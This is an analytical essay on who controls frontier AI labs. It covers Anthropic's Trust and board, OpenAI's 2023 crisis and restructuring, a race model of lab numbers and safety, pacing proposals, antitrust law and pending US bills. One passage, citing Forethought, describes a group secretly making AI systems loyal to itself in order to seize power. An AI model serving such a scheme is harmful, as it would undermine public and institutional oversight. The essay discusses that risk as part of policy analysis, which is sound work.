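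The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and in early October the seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise, could have decided the vote if the board split evenly, unless he had a conflict of interest. No publicly known dispute tested this. Still, it's hard to see why the Trust, whose main power is to appoint four directors, would leave one of those seats empty for over four months just before the company went public.

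The best defence of the Trust is that it is a backstop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees choose directors and give advice, but the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the structure for "key junctures" where its decisions could have effects far beyond the company. If the Trust is meant for such moments, years without a public clash are to be expected and tell us little about what the trustees would do in a crisis. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can block major decisions, which is consistent with the other accounts if the Trust does so through its directors. The Trust must also receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently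 capable model, which gives its directors time to object.

This view also makes the power to override the trustees easier to defend. The five trustees choose their own successors, and nobody elected them. They too could go wrong, for example by becoming careless or pursuing a cause of their own, so a company would take a considerable risk by making them impossible to remove.

As a backstop, the Trust has to be ready to act, and ideally it should be able to judge for itself whether a model is dangerous. The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is vacant. The trustees are capable, and Stubbs has advised the US government on technical questions, but none has made a career of AI alignment, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz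 describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems right.

Another critic, Mikhail Samin, considers both the Trust and the board weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*. He also thinks that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. His claim about opacity was stronger before the share sale. The claim about fundraising doesn't depend on anyone controlling the Trust, because even a fully independent board would face the $70.7 billion of bills due within a year and might reasonably decide that a long pause would ruin the company.

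The Trust's importance should grow as the founders leave. Once their special share lapses, no one else will have comparable control, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company. The board, according to KSL, will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows down anyone trying to replace it. These changes offer some protection in the 2030s or later, but do little for decisions over the next few years, when the founders will probably all still be there.

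### Why OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI has already had the kind of fight over control that Anthropic has avoided. Its nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and investors in the for-profit company had no right to choose directors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts the staff revolt and investor pressure that brought him back.

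Microsoft had no seat on that board, but it had money, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Within three days it had offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that week that Microsoft could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared. The employees also had their own financial reasons, since a planned sale of staff shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt.

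The board could have refused to back down, but it might then have controlled a nonprofit with very few researchers. Microsoft only had to make it easy for employees to leave; it didn't need a vote or a threat to OpenAI's supply of computing power. This is the clearest known case in which a cloud company's resources determined the outcome of a conflict over who runs an AI lab.

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people sometimes suggest. The law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave staff almost no explanation. A board that could point to a dangerous test result might keep many more employees on its side. But evidence about AI risk is rarely that clear, and a board acting early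 enough to be useful would often have to act on ambiguous results.

Anthropic is somewhat less vulnerable to a staff walkout than OpenAI was. Its largest cloud investors are not known to have a licence to its models, so staff who moved to Amazon or Google would have to leave Claude behind. It also buys computing power from several suppliers. But if the Trust used its power to replace the chief executive, it couldn't stop staff from leaving. Several large companies could now hire them and give them chips, and losing even a quarter of its researchers would hurt Anthropic.

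### How OpenAI changed its structure

After Altman's return, OpenAI tried to remove the nonprofit from control of the company. Under the plan it published in December 2024, the for-profit company would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and money for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it was restructuring because it needed far more capital than it had once imagined and investors wanted a conventional structure. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had reserved the right to cut its 2025 investment sharply if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of that year. The need to pay for computing power therefore put pressure on OpenAI's governance, even though no cloud company asked for a vote.

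Opponents could not outvote the investors, so they appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. These officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up control for less than it was worth. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, urged them in April 2025 to block the plan. In May OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control, citing its discussions with both offices.

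In the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, plus a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation has a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. New investment, such as Amazon's, can shrink that stake without giving the investor a say over the board. OpenAI's revised agreement with Microsoft in April 2026 changed who could sell its models but left the Foundation's right to appoint directors in place.

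Two of the terms directly concern safety. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the company considers the model ready. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which lets directors weigh safety against profit in every decision.

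OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance, and they can go to court if it breaks its promises to them or if the Foundation abandons its charitable purpose. No comparable public official oversees Anthropic's trustees. However, state lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a model is safe to release, and a lawsuit takes much longer than a product launch. The attorneys general are more likely to stop OpenAI from abolishing the committee than to correct a bad decision by the committee.

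### Whether the Foundation's control is real

Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, called the Foundation's control "illusory", arguing that since 2023 the nonprofit had largely gone along with the company it was supposed to supervise. When the settlement took effect, nearly every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board, so they could hardly act as an outside check on decisions they had just made as company directors. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

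The Not For Private Gain coalition viewed the outcome more favourably. It thought the new structure fell short of the original but was considerably better than the December 2024 plan, which would have made the nonprofit a rich charity with no power over the technology. Both groups can be right, because the coalition was comparing the outcome with that plan, and Public Citizen with a nonprofit that would really stand up to the company.

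Public Citizen seems closer to the truth about who would prevail today. If Kolter's committee halted a major release, Altman, the staff and the investors would all have reasons to resist, and the Foundation's other directors would have to back the committee against a company they help to run. But the formal rights still matter. In 2023 the board had very few agreed procedures to cite when it had to justify dismissing Altman. A committee with a written power to halt releases, and directors legally required to ignore profit, would be in a stronger position with staff and in court.

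The rule about ignoring profit applies only to decisions about safety and security. A contract to buy $250 billion of computing power looks like an ordinary business decision, so directors may consider profit as they would at any other PBC, even though the contract could determine years later whether OpenAI can afford to hold a model back. The committee could still halt the release, but it would not have made the decision that determined how much halting would cost.

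## Whether fewer, larger developers would be safer

If competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. People who debate this tend to conflate the number, size and ownership of frontier developers, which can change separately. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 changed the lab's owner but not the number of labs. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would leave one fewer lab and create a much larger one, which might still be independent of any hyperscaler. Anthropic has grown enormously, but its bills have too, so size alone doesn't make a developer independent.

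"Capture" is also ambiguous. Companies capture a regulator when they get it to serve them, for example by drafting the rules it enforces. Shareholders capture a lab when a board that should weigh the public interest does what they want. A government captures a lab when it uses contracts or threats to make the lab drop a safety rule, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. Protecting a lab from one kind of capture can expose it to another. A state-run project, for instance, would have no shareholders but very little protection from the state.

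### Why fewer developers might be safer

With fewer labs, an agreement to slow down needs fewer parties and is easier to check. Among three labs, there are three pairs that have to trust each other, and among six there are fifteen. A lab with a large lead can also be more cautious, since one that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) adds that developers in a concentrated market may take more account of accidents and misuse because they have less reason to rush.

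*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this intuition. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

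A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε/µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so *se/µ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s = µ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1.

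The table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1 and shows the probability of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column, but each extra team adds less than the one before. With *e* = 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. This fits both Amodei's claim that removing one developer from a crowded field changes little and the critics' claim that adding one in 2021 changed a lot.

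Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases the risk in this model. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, but they reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

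In the no-information case, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) times the number of teams (*n*), so halving enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. People who want fewer labs for safety reasons should probably be at least as interested in making existing labs less hostile to each other.

Several of the model's assumptions fail when one competitor supplies another and owns shares in it. Capabilities aren't independent, because Google's chips affect how capable Claude is. Enmity isn't equal either. Google gets part of the gain if Anthropic wins, while Anthropic gets nothing if Google wins, so only Google has a financial reason to mind losing less. Information may also be unequal, since the Federal Trade Commission found that cloud partners could see labs' sensitive technical information. And teams in the model care only about how the race ends, whereas a real lab has to pay its suppliers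 every month until then. These differences affect safety in different directions, and the model can't be used to determine their net effect.

### Why fewer developers might be more dangerous

The model includes only disasters, so it leaves out the harm a single very powerful developer might do on purpose. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats this risk as the main objection to merging all Western efforts to build AGI. With a single project, nobody outside would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project would face little pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have much weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would make capture by a government more likely. In the worst case, a small group could secretly make the systems loyal to itself and use them to seize power.

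Forethought also doubts that centralising would make development much safer. Teams inside one project can still race each other. China might respond by speeding up and centralising its own development. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into, but it would attract more determined thieves. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance, and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

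This seems right about the extreme case, but it applies less to going from five labs to three. Three labs could still criticise each other and hire each other's unhappy staff. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI over its priorities partly because they could raise money for their own company.

Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for frontier models tends towards monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, which gives the largest developer the lowest average cost. They want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers, stop developers from extending their power into neighbouring markets, and treat the leaders somewhat like public utilities. So far the tendency has been weaker than the theory suggests, since several companies still compete at the frontier. Serving customers is probably also more expensive than they assumed. Anthropic's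 computing costs were more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes training.

Concentration makes it easier for companies to capture a regulator. The cost of complying with rules is largely fixed and often too high for newcomers, so large companies can gain from regulation that sounds strict. Companies can also lobby to move duties onto others, as Google and Microsoft did when they urged the EU to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the developers.

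Anthropic has faced suspicion both for supporting strict rules and for supporting weak ones. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to say that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. By October, the complaint was that it wanted weak rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a leaked draft that the company had circulated to lawmakers to be much weaker than an existing bill, and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous model. The leak is the stronger evidence because it concerns legal text. It also complicates the argument that being at the frontier gives a careful lab influence over law, because the lab might use that influence to protect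 its business.

### How labs that a giant owns compare with independent ones

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential risk, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were near the top of the summer 2026 edition. They also led in winter 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The institute did not grade Microsoft in that edition.

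On the index, Google DeepMind is much closer to the independent labs than to Meta, so ownership by a technology giant does not determine how careful a lab is. The index is weak evidence for anything more specific. Companies score higher for publishing documents, and their governance grades are higher if they have structures like Anthropic's, which makes the index partly circular as a test of whether independence helps. It also can't show what a company would do if safety became expensive. In the winter edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety.

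DeepMind's history shows more clearly what a lab gives up when it has an owner. Its founders sold to Google on the understanding that an ethics board would oversee the technology. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab.

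There is no public case of Google overruling DeepMind on a serious safety question, and the lab has kept doing respected safety research. But DeepMind has no body like Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation that could insist on a safety measure that Google opposed.

On the other hand, Google has the money to wait. Its parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, roughly three times the first-year shortfall that Anthropic would face in a pause with flat revenue. An owned lab may therefore be better able to afford a pause, even if it has less freedom to decide on one. But having the money hasn't reliably made Google wait. It held its chatbot LaMDA back from general release, partly over safety and its reputation, and then launched Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. That episode supports the case for fewer competitors, because a rival led Google to change its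 mind.

### What shared ownership does to rivalry

Microsoft holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google holds shares in Anthropic while building Gemini. This shared ownership should make the race somewhat less hostile. If OpenAI delayed a model and its customers moved to Claude, Microsoft's OpenAI stake would lose value, but its Anthropic stake would gain, and Microsoft would still collect fees from customers who bought Claude through its cloud. It would therefore have less reason to rush OpenAI than an investor who owned only OpenAI, though its stake in OpenAI is far larger than its stake in Anthropic.

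But holding stakes in both labs protects an investor only if one lab keeps going. If both slowed down at the same time, both stakes would lose value and demand for computing power would grow more slowly. Shared owners may therefore tolerate a pause by one lab but oppose a joint pause, which is what safety advocates mostly want. Google's position is similar, except that a pause by Anthropic alone could directly help Gemini.

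A shareholder in two rivals could also pass information between them or quietly discourage them from competing. Contracts and competition law limit this. But as suppliers, Microsoft and Google learn years in advance how much computing power a lab plans to use, which is a fairly good clue to its ambitions.

### Pacing the frontier

Labs could also agree to slow down without changing the number of competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that this would need rivals and governments to take part. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures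 Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a jurisdiction.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. By Amodei's account, Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step. It later adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one, which is far shorter than the wait it wants the law to require. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

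Investors did not seem to mind these measures. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the wait and a training delay, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). This is mildly reassuring about shareholder pressure, but the sacrifices were small, and Amodei was asking lawmakers to impose larger ones on everyone.

Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. On this view, the United States should pause soon and try very hard for an international deal. If that is right, merging American labs would not help much, because safety would depend mainly on an agreement between governments.

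OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that each lab could adopt individually. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan also warned that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

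In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such curves would raise the risk, since teams cut more corners on safety when they know they are evenly matched. But labs need some information about each other to check that an agreement is being kept. Publishing is probably worth it if it leads to limits, but it could increase the risk if the labs only learn how close the race is.

### What competition law allows

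The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab may slow down on its own or ask Congress to slow everyone down. A deal among rivals to release models later is much riskier legally, even if they mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

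Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their case rests largely on Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreeing with Amodei on the day the essay came out, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down individually. They would have to prove an agreement, and friendly public replies may not amount to one. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more specific than those replies.

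Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one. Companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration criticized the request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The worry about moat-digging is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down can also protect the companies that are already ahead. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek suggested a more modest fix, in which competition authorities would publish guidance on the kinds of safety agreement they would permit.

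Coordination is easier when it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This is a good example of rivals handling a danger together, and it was surely simpler with only two discoverers. It also shows the limits of one lab's restraint, since OpenAI would have found the weaknesses even if Anthropic had found them and kept silent.

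### Whether pending laws would replace voluntary restraint

In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since six companies signed, the number of signatories was apparently not the obstacle to a stricter agreement. Earlier that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) had joined other organisations in asking senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

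*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests models | Rules on release | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |
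| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval first | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Regulator can cap growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

Only the SAFE AI Act would address the case where voluntary restraint is weakest, a close race between labs that each fear the others won't stop. It would also cover models that a company uses internally, which matters if the main danger is AI that builds better AI. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, and Anthropic has told investors that AI may be about to greatly speed up its research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, though someone would first have to notice the emergency and convince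 the Secretary.

A legal cap on growth would remove a lab's fear that rivals will overtake it while it waits, but the lab would still owe its suppliers payments unless their contracts excuse delays required by law. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed commitments that make sense only if they keep growing quickly, so they and the cloud companies expecting the money would have a strong financial reason to lobby for a loose cap.
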